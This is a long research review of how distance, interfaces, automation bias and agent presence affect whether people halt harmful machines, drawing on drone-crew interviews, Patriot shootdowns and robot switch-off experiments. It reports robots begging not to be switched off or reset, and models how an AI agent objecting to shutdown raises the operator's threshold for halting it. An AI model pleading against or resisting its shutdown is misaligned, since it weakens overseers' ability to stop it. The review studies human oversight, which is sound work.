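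Campo was a US Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown drones. He interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators (the crew members who aim the camera and guide the weapon) from 13 squadrons, all of whom had killed someone by drone. Only 3.6 percent reported no psychological reaction to their first kill. Many felt satisfied that they had done their job, and over a fifth had both good and bad feelings about the same event. All 111 rejected the idea that the work was like a video game, some of them angrily.

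Lee's interviews with British drone crews suggest the same thing. Between 2016 and 2018 he interviewed 45 serving and 21 former Reaper crew members, along with 24 spouses and partners, and watched crews at work. One pilot described following a man for weeks, seeing him play with his children, and then keeping the aircraft overhead after the strike while the family received the body. A fast jet would usually have left by then. Lee also sat behind a sensor operator who held his breath for the half-minute a missile was in flight, then said his heart was beating out of his chest.

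There is some evidence for detachment too. About 16 percent of Campo's interviewees said they sometimes or often felt mentally disconnected from the fighting. One of them wanted to feel that way because it prevented remorse. One of Lee's crew members described being "absolutely cold" during a strike, his heart rate barely changing, and another admitted that he missed the thrill. The psychologist Albert Bandura cites euphemisms such as "jackpot" as a way drone crews morally disengage from killing. Lee heard some euphemisms, but he argues that they are common throughout the armed forces.

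The interviews are strong evidence against the idea that drone crews feel nothing. They are weaker evidence against Grossman's claim that distance makes killing easier, because neither researcher interviewed a matched group who had killed at close range. A drone pilot can be deeply affected by a killing and still find it easier than killing with a knife. *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021), which deals with France, also examines the supposed link between distance and readiness to kill, and concludes that drone warfare isn't really remote.

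More recent work suggests that the screen can even make killing harder to bear. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people who work with swarms of drones, points out that remote operators see human bodies up close but can't help anyone. They also lack the sense of permission that soldiers get from being in danger themselves. One of Lee's sensor operators had spent three days on a school trip with children, and 18 hours after getting home he was at work, watching a prisoner being beheaded and unable to stop it.

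Campo tested in two ways whether more detail involves crews more, as it should if close-up detail is what involves them, and found no effect. Crews with high-definition video reacted no differently from those with the older standard picture, although some noticed more gore. Crews who had tracked a target for a long time also reacted no differently from those who hadn't, and all of them denied forming a personal connection with the target.

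This fits poorly with Lee's account but doesn't refute it. Even the older picture showed a person, so Campo compared a good view with a better one. Long tracking may also make a crew surer that they have the right man, which could offset any sympathy they develop for him.

Responsibility mattered much more in Campo's results. Compared with a first kill, a bad emotional reaction was 3.0 times as likely when friendly troops were in danger, 4.1 times as likely when the strike caused or nearly caused collateral damage, and 7.2 times as likely when it caused or nearly caused unintended casualties. Campo also points out that crews can watch recordings of other people's strikes without any apparent widespread distress. One pilot said he had to tell young intelligence staff in his squadron, who hadn't fired the weapon, to calm down because they were so excited about the killing.

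This suggests that photographs of patients may do less to make the hospital supervisor halt the agent than a clear sense that she is responsible for the cancellations. If she attributes the cancellations to the agent, she may look at the patients' faces much as the intelligence staff looked at the strike.

### Rates of post-traumatic stress

People often cite post-traumatic stress as evidence on this question, but the findings are mixed. Katz and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Wayne Chappelle and colleagues in which US Air Force drone operators had fewer symptoms than combat soldiers. They contrast it with a 2013 paper by Otto and Webber that found drone pilots had mental health disorders about as often as Air Force pilots who flew in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars. About one drone pilot in 12 received a first diagnosis. Lee's impression is that the rate among British Reaper crews is not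 very different from the 6.9 percent reported for British ground troops in Afghanistan, but he didn't measure it.

These rates are weak evidence about the effect of distance, because drone operators tend to blame their distress more on long hours and shift work than on killing. Almost everyone Lee spoke to mentioned tiredness. The rates are even weaker evidence about willingness to halt, because distress after a strike doesn't show that a person was ready to stop it, and someone who stops a bad strike in time may have nothing to be distressed about.

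### Strikes that crews stopped

Campo's interviews provide some direct evidence on stopping, though nobody has compared how often crews stop a strike at different distances or with different amounts of detail. He asked some interviewees whether they had ever come close to firing but not fired. Twenty-two people, over a third of those he asked, described delaying or refusing a strike they had been told to carry out. They told very similar stories: something about the situation or the identification of the target "did not feel right", so they checked, built up their own picture of what was happening, and then recommended or demanded a different course. All 22 believed they had prevented unintended casualties.

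Campo takes this as evidence against Grossman, since people who find killing easy shouldn't hesitate over it. That doesn't quite follow, because the 22 mostly doubted that they had the right target, and a person with no qualms about killing an enemy can still refuse to fire at someone who might be a farmer. In the inequality's terms, they stopped because *p*, their belief that the strike would do wrong, was high. The camera probably helped by giving them something to check, as the photographs in patients' records probably did for clinicians.

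Refusals from reluctance to kill were rarer. Four of Campo's interviewees, about 4 percent, had opted out of a strike for this reason. Four more said they disliked killing but would do it out of duty or to avoid letting the squadron down. The psychologist at one Air Force wing said ten crew members there had been off flying duty in the previous four years because of an aversion to killing. Lee met two people who could no longer kill even a positively identified enemy in an authorised strike. When one of them had to choose which of two men to hit, he asked himself what right he had to decide.

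So some people do refuse from thousands of kilometres away, contrary to Grossman's remark about bombers and artillery, but the true refusal rate is hard to estimate. Campo interviewed only people who had killed, which leaves out anyone who refused from the start or left before their first strike. His interviewees were also describing their own good judgement to a fellow officer, and he could not count the doubtful strikes that went ahead. Few other accounts exist to check his against. Jevglevskaja and Galliott observe that, almost two decades after the first armed Predator mission, only a handful of airmen had told their stories publicly.

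In *There is a spectrum of responses to killing far-off enemies* (Brookman-Byrne, 2020), Lee says that British drone crews have an explicit right to stop. A pilot may refuse a shot, and a crew may abort a strike while the weapon is in the air, for example if a civilian walks into the blast zone. None of the people Lee interviewed wished they could take back a particular strike, and he suspects that the right to refuse is one reason.

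Lee also reports that crews may fire only once for every five or six times they begin the process or are called in for a possible strike. A strike can end because the rules don't allow it, because civilians are too close, or because somebody else withholds permission, so this ratio doesn't mean that crews refuse 80 percent or more of strikes.

Stopping a strike can also be hard on the crew. Ross, one of Lee's interviewees, said the strikes that didn't happen were the ones that troubled him, because the tension had no release and the enemy was still out there to hurt people. Others worry about what colleagues will think. One of Campo's interviewees refused to fly again with a pilot who had announced at the start that he was "not a shooter". Another said that carrying out a strike gave a person "street cred". The machine these crews operate has almost no social presence, so any awkwardness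 in stopping comes from other people.

Headquarters, intelligence agencies and the squadron's own operations room can all watch a British crew's video live, and the squadron may replay a strike at the morning briefing. Some of Milgram's teachers cheated when the experimenter was only on the telephone, but a drone crew can't fake a shot when so many people can see it. Two of the four people in Campo's study who opted out got the flying schedule changed so that they wouldn't have to strike, and hid the reason from their commanders. An operator who is uneasy about an AI agent might do something similar, such as swapping shifts or quietly correcting its mistakes by hand. She would avoid an argument, but the agent would keep running.

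For most of a strike, the crew can stop it by doing nothing, as Milgram's teachers could stop the shocks. Once the weapon is in flight, they have to act to abort it, which is closer to halting an AI agent. They may have only half a minute, but they are already watching the spot where the weapon will land and can see a civilian walk into it. A supervisor of an AI agent may have hours to press stop, but if her screen shows only "41 appointments changed", she can't tell from it that she should.

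## Weapon-control interfaces: why operators fail to veto a machine

An armed drone fires only if its crew acts, but a Patriot battery, part of the US Army's main ground-based defence against missiles and aircraft, can fire without its operator acting. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has studied Patriot since the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system can't fire until the operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it.

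In *supervisory control*, a machine proposes actions or carries them out, and a person watches and may veto them. A veto counts as a halt in both Patriot modes, because the operator either refuses an action or interrupts one. An operator who is slow, distracted or undecided prevents the shot in semi-automatic mode but allows it in automatic mode. The hospital's booking agent resembles the automatic mode because it cancels appointments without asking.

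The operator needs the interface both to notice a problem and to act on it. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) lists monitoring a weapon and deactivating or overriding it as the two critical means of control that an interface provides.

### The moral buffer

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that an interface can also make people less inclined to use their veto. She made this argument about weapons in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) and extended it to medicine in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006). She uses *moral buffer* to mean an interface or process that lets people feel removed from the harm they do through it. Such a buffer can make it easier for people to engage in what Bandura calls moral disengagement, a separate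 process that happens in their own minds.

Cummings first argues from distance that someone who launches a missile from 1,000 miles away knows that people will suffer but perceives none of it. She cites Grossman and Milgram, who both give her less support than she suggests. Grossman reports that almost nobody refuses to fire from far away, which the drone crews' refusals contradict. She also writes that 70 percent of Milgram's participants refused when they could see the learner, but that figure comes from the condition in which they had to hold his hand down.

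Cummings then argues that users come to see the computer as the one acting, especially when it does a lot on its own and gives little feedback. Airline pilots ask of their flight computers, "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" In a 1997 interview study that Cummings cites, 29 male computer science students tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. She infers that people who blame the computer will feel less responsible themselves. That may be right, but people can blame a computer and still feel just as responsible, and the students were giving opinions rather than operating anything.

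A plainer interface may not make an AI system easier to stop. The pilots' computers had no face or persona, but the lack of feedback made them seem to act by themselves. A terse log that lists cancellations without reasons might give the same impression of the booking agent, so removing Ava's voice wouldn't be enough.

The last step concerns authority, and Cummings's example is APACHE, a program that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment of a seriously ill patient would be futile. Its designers meant it for consultation only, but because it has been reliable, overworked staff could start to treat its output as the default. A doctor could then say that the computer had made the decision to turn off life support. Cummings warns of this possibility but doesn't describe a hospital where it happened.

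In the inequality, distance and misplaced blame both lower H, the weight the operator gives the harm when deciding. Authority mainly lowers p, the operator's belief that the system is wrong.

### A cheerful dog and a missing number

The friendliest of Cummings's interfaces is an Excel-based program for planning missile strikes, whose help feature appears as a happy, cute dog. She thinks this makes planning people's deaths feel like a game. Operators can cancel a mission without interrupting or contradicting the dog, so unlike Ava, it adds nothing to the social discomfort of stopping (S). If the dog affects their decisions, it does so by making the harm seem less serious. Cummings reports no comparison with a version without the dog.

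Her other examples mostly involve missing or confusing information. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. The controllers believed the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing away. Their display didn't show how fast its altitude was changing, so they had to work it out in their heads or on paper from readings taken at different times. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients lethal doses while its screen showed only "Malfunction 54".

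An operator with perfect sympathy for the victims could have made the same mistakes, because these interfaces did not show people what they needed to recognise an error. This is a problem with p, whereas a moral buffer should affect people who already know they are doing harm.

### Two friendly aircraft

Cummings discusses the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 alongside the *Vincennes*. The first killed the two crew of a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from Iraq on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry.

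The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the system mistook a Tornado aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Tornado had just begun its descent, and its flight path matched the computer's very broad definition of such a missile. A symbol on the crew's screen indicated that the missile was coming straight at them. The system sent the aircraft an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply, and the crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed.

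The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. Cummings writes that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto a computer solution. The two figures may measure different things, since the minute covers the whole decision. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the board thought the system would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

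The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered launchers onto standby, so that a system in automatic mode couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In Hawley's account, radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the display. The tactical director at battalion headquarters said, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and with no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor hit the F/A-18.

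US Central Command gave a somewhat different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, and that each one's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The launch was deliberate in this account, whereas in Hawley's a standby order meant to give commanders a second look had the effect of an order to fire.

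The operators could still have aborted the missile after launch. An Army board thought the tactical director had enough evidence to abort it and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls that judgment hindsight bias. Central Command eventually said no disciplinary action was warranted.

Nobody was shot down in a third incident, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). A crew left its Patriot on automatic while taking cover, so nobody was there to use the crew's veto when the system mistook an American F-16 for an enemy and targeted it.

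### How far the interface was to blame

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| What the display showed | An anti-radiation missile heading for the battery | A ballistic missile |
| Outside information | Little, since the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US | Reports from other units, which repeated the same error |
| Training | Fire early and trust the system | The same |
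| What a halt required | Not firing | Leaving launchers on standby, or aborting the missile in flight |

The display contributed to both deaths. The crews lacked evidence that anyone was aboard and thought they were shooting at unmanned missiles. They had no victims in mind, so distance from the victims can't have dulled their sympathy, and the display hardly acted as a moral buffer. The RAF board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

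Time pressure is a rival explanation for operators' failure to veto, but it can't be entirely separated from the display. A clear screen leaves the operator more time to think, whereas the *Vincennes* controllers had to spend their time on arithmetic.

The official reviews put more weight on training and trust. The RAF board listed firing doctrine and training among eight contributory factors, along with a fault in the Tornado's own identification system. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley describes a culture of "trusting the system without question", which grew stronger after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. Tests had repeatedly shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but operator training, which consisted largely of rote drills, never covered this. Hawley blames the operators less than the people who automated the system without working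 out what humans would still have to do, or whether they could do it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also found that operators had learned to trust the software. It judged that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but not a war with nine engagements of enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties. It recommended giving operators more control.

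Those numbers help explain why trust came so easily. Two wrong shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which makes the system look almost perfect. But US Patriot units engaged only 11 targets, and 2 of them, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft. The 18 percent figure is the relevant one for an operator deciding whether to veto a shot. It is very uncertain with so few cases (a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent), and nobody could have known it beforehand.

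Even an operator who did know it might have fired. With p at 0.18, the inequality favours a veto only if the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than 5.5 times the harm of stopping. Stopping could do serious harm here, since a real missile could kill the crew or the troops they are protecting. Telling operators to be braver would therefore do little good. They needed a way to find out more before the minute was up, and in the Tornado's case they could probably have done so by waiting.

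After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, so the system would no longer fire if operators did nothing. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to get permission. Approval prompts in software also trade speed for safety, but they usually leave more time to decide.

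A more recent case suggests that this kind of mistake doesn't require automation. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s, mistaking them for anti-ship missiles, and shot one down. Its commanding officer made the decision, which the Navy found "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the identification system and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the Navy also criticised a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that the crew didn't challenge the commanding officer's decision firmly enough.

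### Automation bias in the laboratory

Hawley diagnosed the Patriot crews with *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers divide the resulting errors into errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's advice despite other evidence that it is wrong. The error of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was only partly one of commission, because the crew had little other evidence.

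The experiment that Cummings cites gave people better conditions than that. Skitka and colleagues (1999) had participants monitor gauges while doing a tracking task, with an automated aid that sometimes gave wrong instructions. Participants could check the instructions against other information, but 39 of 40 made errors of commission. Cummings takes this to mean that they "almost always" followed wrong advice, but the count doesn't show how often each person did so.

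In a follow-up in 2000, participants in a flight simulation were told that they would have to justify their strategies and results, and they made fewer errors of both kinds and performed better overall. As with the drone crews, responsibility seems to matter. The hospital could ask the booking supervisor to explain each week why she let the agent's cancellations stand. Neither experiment involved weapons, however, and a wrong answer would not have killed anyone.

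These results also suggest that people can defer to a machine that has no social presence. The aid in the gauge experiment gave instructions, and the Patriot display showed symbols. Some of Patriot's authority came from the Army, which had taught its crews to believe the display, much as the robot experimenter in Poland got authority from a university.

Better training should help, but Patriot's record isn't encouraging. The Army added incidents like the 2003 shootdowns to its courses and taught operators to question the system's classifications. A decade after the shootdowns, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, still found that training didn't prepare operators for complex engagements. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise such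 a system at all.

Cummings later put more weight on time pressure and biased judgement. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that a person who must make a life-and-death decision in seconds, with too much information, isn't really in control. She would rather have people approve targets in advance, and would require proof that a weapon identifies targets better than humans do. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, is more optimistic, arguing that people can use such weapons as extensions of their own will and remain responsible for the results.

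### What would test the moral buffer

Cummings based her concept of the moral buffer on other people's findings about obedience, distance and blame. Her 2006 paper contains no experiment comparing how people veto a machine through a buffering interface and through a different one. The ladybird experiments come closer, but the students in them did the killing themselves and had no machine's decision to veto.

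A direct test could have people supervise an agent that cancels small, real payments to other participants, sometimes by mistake. Experimenters would randomly assign each supervisor to see recipients either as case numbers or as names with photographs. The photographs must not help anyone tell a mistaken cancellation from a correct one, or the test would measure the effect of better information instead of stronger feeling. Time limits, training and the agent's error rate would have to be the same for everyone. Experimenters could also randomly assign supervisors to a plain agent or one with a cheerful character, which would test Cummings's worry about the dog.

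The pattern of vetoes could then distinguish between the explanations. If the case number works as a moral buffer, supervisors who see it should veto fewer cancellations, both mistaken and correct, because each mistake matters less to them. If an interface fails by withholding information, its users should instead get worse at telling mistaken cancellations from correct ones.

The experiment would need about 390 people for each version of the interface, with one decision per person, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the veto rate from 50 to 40 percent.

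## The same agent in text, on a screen and in the room

In a real shootdown, the display, training and time pressure all affect the crew's decisions at once. Laboratory experiments can better isolate the effect of distance by keeping the agent the same and changing only whether people meet it as text, on a screen or in the room.

Most of these experiments were designed to find out whether roboticists could use an on-screen agent in their studies instead of a robot, since robots are expensive and break easily. Powers, Kiesler and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot*, noted that there was still little evidence that people respond to the two differently. Given that aim, researchers have mostly measured liking, persuasion and learning, and only a few experiments come close to measuring whether people stop something.

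### A virtual learner, seen or in text

*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) moved Milgram's procedure into virtual reality. The 34 participants, staff and students at University College London, sat at a desk with a shock machine, surrounded by projection screens. Through what looked like a window they saw the learner, a computer-animated woman of about 30. They read her word puzzles, and after each wrong answer they turned the voltage up a step and pressed a button. She got 20 of the 32 puzzles wrong. The participants all knew she was a computer character and the shocks weren't real.

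For 23 participants, she stayed in view and spoke. She became more and more distressed, protested that she had "never agreed to this" and demanded to stop. After the 19th shock, her head slumped forward and she stopped responding. For the other 11, the window closed after a few seconds of introductions. After that, her answers appeared as text, and she never protested. In both groups, a real experimenter sat beside the participant. He told anyone who hesitated that continuing was best for the experiment, but that they could stop whenever they wanted.

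| | Learner seen and heard (23 people) | Learner in text (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before the 20th shock | 6 | 0 |
| Stopped, or said afterwards that they had wanted to | 12 | 1 |
| Average heart rate at rest, early in the test and late in the test (beats per minute) | 70.2, 74.4, 78.0 | 77.7, 82.0, 78.7 |
| Median rating of bodily symptoms such as trembling, before and after | 7.6, 14.8 | 12.1, 17.4 |
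| Median wait before announcing a shock when she first fell silent near the end | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |

Three of the six who stopped did so only when the learner seemed to have lost consciousness. The others stopped after 18, 16 and 9 shocks. If the two groups didn't really differ, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven (using Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). Slater and colleagues excluded another participant, who could see the learner and stopped after five shocks. Including that person would make the figure about one in 14.

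A better reason to take the six withdrawals seriously is that people almost never quit virtual-reality experiments. Slater and colleagues had run such experiments with hundreds of people since the early 1990s, and at most about five had left early, all because the equipment made them feel sick.

The difference in wanting to stop is more reliable, at 52 percent compared with 9 percent. Five of the 12 who wanted to stop knew Milgram's study well, but this knowledge had no significant effect. Half of the 12 carried on, although they would have lost nothing by quitting and the experimenter kept telling them they could stop.

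The bodily measures mostly agree. By the end of the test, average heart rate was about 8 beats per minute above its resting level in people who could see the learner, and 1 beat above in the text group. Skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, was also higher in those who could see her. The self-ratings are weaker evidence. Their rise was statistically significant only in the group that could see her, but that group was larger, and the median rose by 7.2 points there and 5.3 in the text group, a small difference.

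The waiting times may be more informative about behaviour. The rules counted silence as a wrong answer, so when the learner stopped responding, participants were supposed to announce a shock. One person who could see her waited 78 seconds, and eight read the question out again, which nobody in the text group did. Two people also admitted to stressing the correct answers to help her. Participants who waited were reluctant to continue, whereas people who hesitate before switching off a robot may be reluctant to stop it.

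### Sight or protest?

The visible learner differed from the hidden one, who communicated by text, in two ways: people could see and hear her, and she protested. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. Slater and colleagues attribute the difference in skin conductance to her visible presence and the changes in heart rate to her protests, but either could explain both. They acknowledge they don't know what would have happened if the hidden learner had protested in text.

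Two hints conflict on whether seeing the learner has an effect before she protests. The two groups' skin conductance didn't differ significantly during the early shocks, when the visible learner was still fairly calm, then diverged as she became distressed. This suggests that seeing her had little effect until she protested. But in a pilot study, three people saw a learner who never protested or showed discomfort, and one of the three felt uneasy about continuing and thought she looked uncomfortable.

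The experiment tested a text agent that didn't protest and a visible agent that did, but it didn't test a text agent that protested. This gap matters because many AI systems communicate only in text, and they can still write that they don't want their operator to shut them down. Of the three, the protesting text agent is the one an operator is most likely to meet.

### A robot in the room or on video

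Video comparisons avoid part of this problem, because the agent does and says the same things in both forms. In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge, Hart and Kim, 2011), people moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. People greeted the robot and cooperated with it readily in both cases, but they were more likely to follow an unusual request, to throw books away, when it was in the room.

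Difficulty seeing what the robot was pointing at doesn't fully explain why people complied less over video. The researchers gave some participants a video feed with extra three-dimensional information that made the gestures clear, and they still complied less than participants in the room with the robot.

People may have trusted the robot more when it was beside them and assumed that it had a reason for the request. They may also have found it more awkward to refuse. In the inequality, trust lowers *p*, the operator's belief that something is wrong, and awkwardness raises *S*, the social discomfort of stopping. Presence made no clear difference to ordinary cooperation, but it mattered when people had cause to doubt the robot's request. An operator deciding whether to halt a system is usually in doubt too.

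*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing halting. Participants practised finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images, with a coach called Alex either beside them or on live video from the next room. Alex was a person, a small humanoid Nao robot, or a modified Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. Participants saw fake scores that were just good enough to pass, and they could press a button to move on to a test whenever they felt ready. The first four times they pressed it, Alex urged them to keep practising, in words adapted from Milgram's prods. The fifth press ended the session.

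After first trying to stop, people went on for an average of 936 seconds with Alex in the room and 700 seconds with Alex on video. The difference of about four minutes just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but narrowly passed it once the researchers allowed for how long each person had practised beforehand. The number of images people examined didn't differ significantly. Whether Alex was human mattered much more. People continued for an average of 1,292 seconds with the human coach, 574 with the Nao and 588 with the Roomba. Two people, both with the Roomba, ignored the coach completely and pressed the button five times without practising further.

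Only 60 people remained in the analysis, ten for each version of Alex. Haring and colleagues excluded seven who didn't finish within the hour, some of whom may have been the most compliant. Including them could have enlarged or removed the effect of presence, depending on which coach they had. The averages of 936 and 700 seconds also combine the human coach with the robots, so the effect for robots alone is even less certain.

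The effect is nevertheless in the expected direction. Milgram found a far larger drop in obedience when his experimenter gave orders by telephone, but a telephone hides the experimenter's face as well as his body, while a coach on live video can still turn to look at the participant.

*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments that compared robots in the room, robots on screens and animated characters. Robots in the room were generally more persuasive, and people saw them more positively and performed better with them. Being in the room seems to have mattered more than having a body, since people responded to a filmed robot much as they did to an animated character. If so, it should matter little whether a hospital gives Ava the on-screen face of a robot or a cartoon.

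Li assessed the direction of the effects, not their size, so the survey doesn't show whether presence matters a little or a lot. Studies that find no difference are also harder to publish, which would make the pattern look more consistent than it is.

Comparisons that include a voice without a picture are rarer. *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* reports an experiment in which 100 people solved puzzles. Some got personalised advice from the same robot tutor as a voice, on video or in the room, while others got random advice or none. People learned more with the robot in the room, possibly because they paid more attention to its advice, but the experiment didn't require anyone to overrule it.

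### Predicting what happens when the agent is the one to stop

In each case, people were more willing to do what the agent asked when it was near. The virtual learner begged them to stop the procedure, and they were more willing to stop when it was near. Bainbridge's robot asked them to throw books away and Alex asked them to keep practising, and they were more willing to comply when the robots were near. Nearness seems to give an agent's requests more weight, whatever the requests are.

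The inequality needs another term to allow for this. Slater's participants knew that nobody was in pain, so *p* was 0 and, on the original version, nobody should have stopped. Some did because carrying on felt bad. Let *K* be this social discomfort of letting things continue. A person then halts when

**p × H + K > C + S**

A nearer agent raises *K* if it asks to stop and *S* if it asks to continue. An AI system should therefore be harder to halt in the room than in text if it objects to being halted, which amounts to asking to continue, and easier if it asks its operator to stop it.

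Suppose again that the hospital supervisor would accept 40 minutes of tedium to prevent the harm (H = 40) and that stopping the agent is as bad for her as 15 minutes of tedium (C = 15). Suppose also that the agent's request counts for 3 minutes in text and 9 in the room. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones. The table shows how strongly she must believe that something is wrong before she halts the agent, which is (C + S − K) / H.

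| What the agent says | In text | In the room |
|---|---|---|
| It objects to being stopped | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Nothing | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| It asks her to stop it | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The middle row assumes that only requests matter. If nearness works through sympathy, a silent robot should also be harder to halt in the room, at least for people who think that shutting it down is bad for it. If nearness works through the awkwardness of refusing a request, a silent robot should be no harder to halt than a silent log. An experiment with all six versions could help show which explanation is right.

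The prediction might fail for several reasons. The virtual learner appeared to be in pain, whereas people may not see a shutdown as harming a machine. Someone in the same room as a robot can also see it drop things or go the wrong way, which would raise *p*. A plea can also arouse suspicion. Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) had a human or a robot, on a screen or in the room, offer people either a cookie or a cookie plus $2. The extra money made people suspect a catch. A booking agent that pleads to stay on might similarly make its supervisor wonder what has gone wrong with it.

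The closest thing to a test is a University of Manitoba study that Stela Seo and colleagues describe in Robohub's *Would you feel sorry for a simulated robot?* People played Sudoku with a robot that then caught a virus, behaved more and more strangely and said it was afraid of being reset and losing its memory. A researcher reset it, and it introduced itself again in a new voice. Some people met a real robot and others an on-screen simulation with the same look, voice and lines. Those who met the real robot rated their empathy for it about 10 percent higher than the others did for the simulation.

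This supports the idea that nearness raises *S* when an agent objects. But the researcher did the resetting, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants would have been slower to do it themselves. Horstmann and colleagues let people decide whether to switch off a robot that objected, but they didn't compare it with a text or video version. The prediction seems to be untested. Testing it would require an experiment in which people can halt the same objecting agent in text, on a screen or in the room.

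### The position of the off button

The position of a physical robot's off button determines how close the operator has to come to stop it. Bainbridge and colleagues found that people gave a robot more personal space when it was in the room than when it was on video. A button on the robot's chest or back requires the operator to enter that space and touch the machine, while a button on a desk doesn't. If closeness adds to the discomfort of stopping the robot, people should be slower to use the button on its body.

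Walking over to the robot also takes time and effort, which belong to *C*, the practical burden. An experiment that compared a button on the robot with one under the participant's hand would mix up this burden with the effect of being close to the robot. The second button should be as far from the participant as the robot is, but in another direction, so that only one of the walks ends beside the robot.

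The desk button would also help distinguish awkwardness from sympathy. If the robot doesn't appear to notice the button being pressed, stopping the robot should be easier for people who dislike refusing it to its face, but not for those who feel sorry for it. However, an operator using a button in another room may not see the robot go wrong.

Distance also affects what a person sees after pressing the off button. In *It was Tragic* (2025), people sorted screws while an industrial robot arm on the table moved as if interested in their work. They then turned it off with a button. The researchers varied how the arm moved as it shut down, and in one version it seemed to fall asleep. That movement comes too late to affect the decision to press the button, but it could affect the next one. Someone who works beside the arm sees the movement every time, while someone who stops the arm from another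 building may see only a status light change.

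## Robots that people are asked to switch off

In the Manitoba experiment with the robot that caught a virus, a researcher reset the robot while the participant watched. In other experiments, the participant controls the switch. These are closer to the hospital supervisor's situation than Milgram's experiments are, because they measure whether a person turns off a working machine, which in most cases pleads to stay on.

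### A robot with a memory to lose

*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) takes its idea from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which an astronaut disconnects the computer HAL and its speech slows as its functions fail. The study used the iCat, a cat-like robot 38 centimetres tall with a movable face. Each participant teamed up with it for eight minutes to play Mastermind, a game of working out a hidden combination of colours. The robot made good suggestions in some sessions and poor ones in others. It was also either agreeable, asking whether it might make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn.

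Participants were told beforehand that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. The experimenter gave the order by walkie-talkie from another room. The robot immediately started to beg, saying things such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" Participants switched it off by turning a dial. The robot spoke more slowly the further they turned it, and sped up again if they turned it back. Nobody urged them on, and they were free to leave the robot running.

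All the participants switched the robot off. The table shows their average hesitation time, measured from the order until the dial reached the off position.

| | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unintelligent robot | 11.8 seconds (11 people) | 17.7 seconds (11 people) |
| Intelligent robot | 15.3 seconds (8 people) | 34.5 seconds (8 people) |

People took almost three times as long to switch off the intelligent, agreeable robot as the unintelligent, disagreeable one. Nearly all of this time passed before they touched the dial. Turning it, which made the robot's voice fade, took only a second or two on average.

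The figure of 34.5 seconds is very imprecise because it comes from only eight people, whose times varied widely. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 54 seconds. The effect of intelligence only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). The researchers dropped 11 of the 49 participants, seven of them because a software fault had given them the same puzzle repeatedly. Bartneck and colleagues ask readers to treat the results "with great care".

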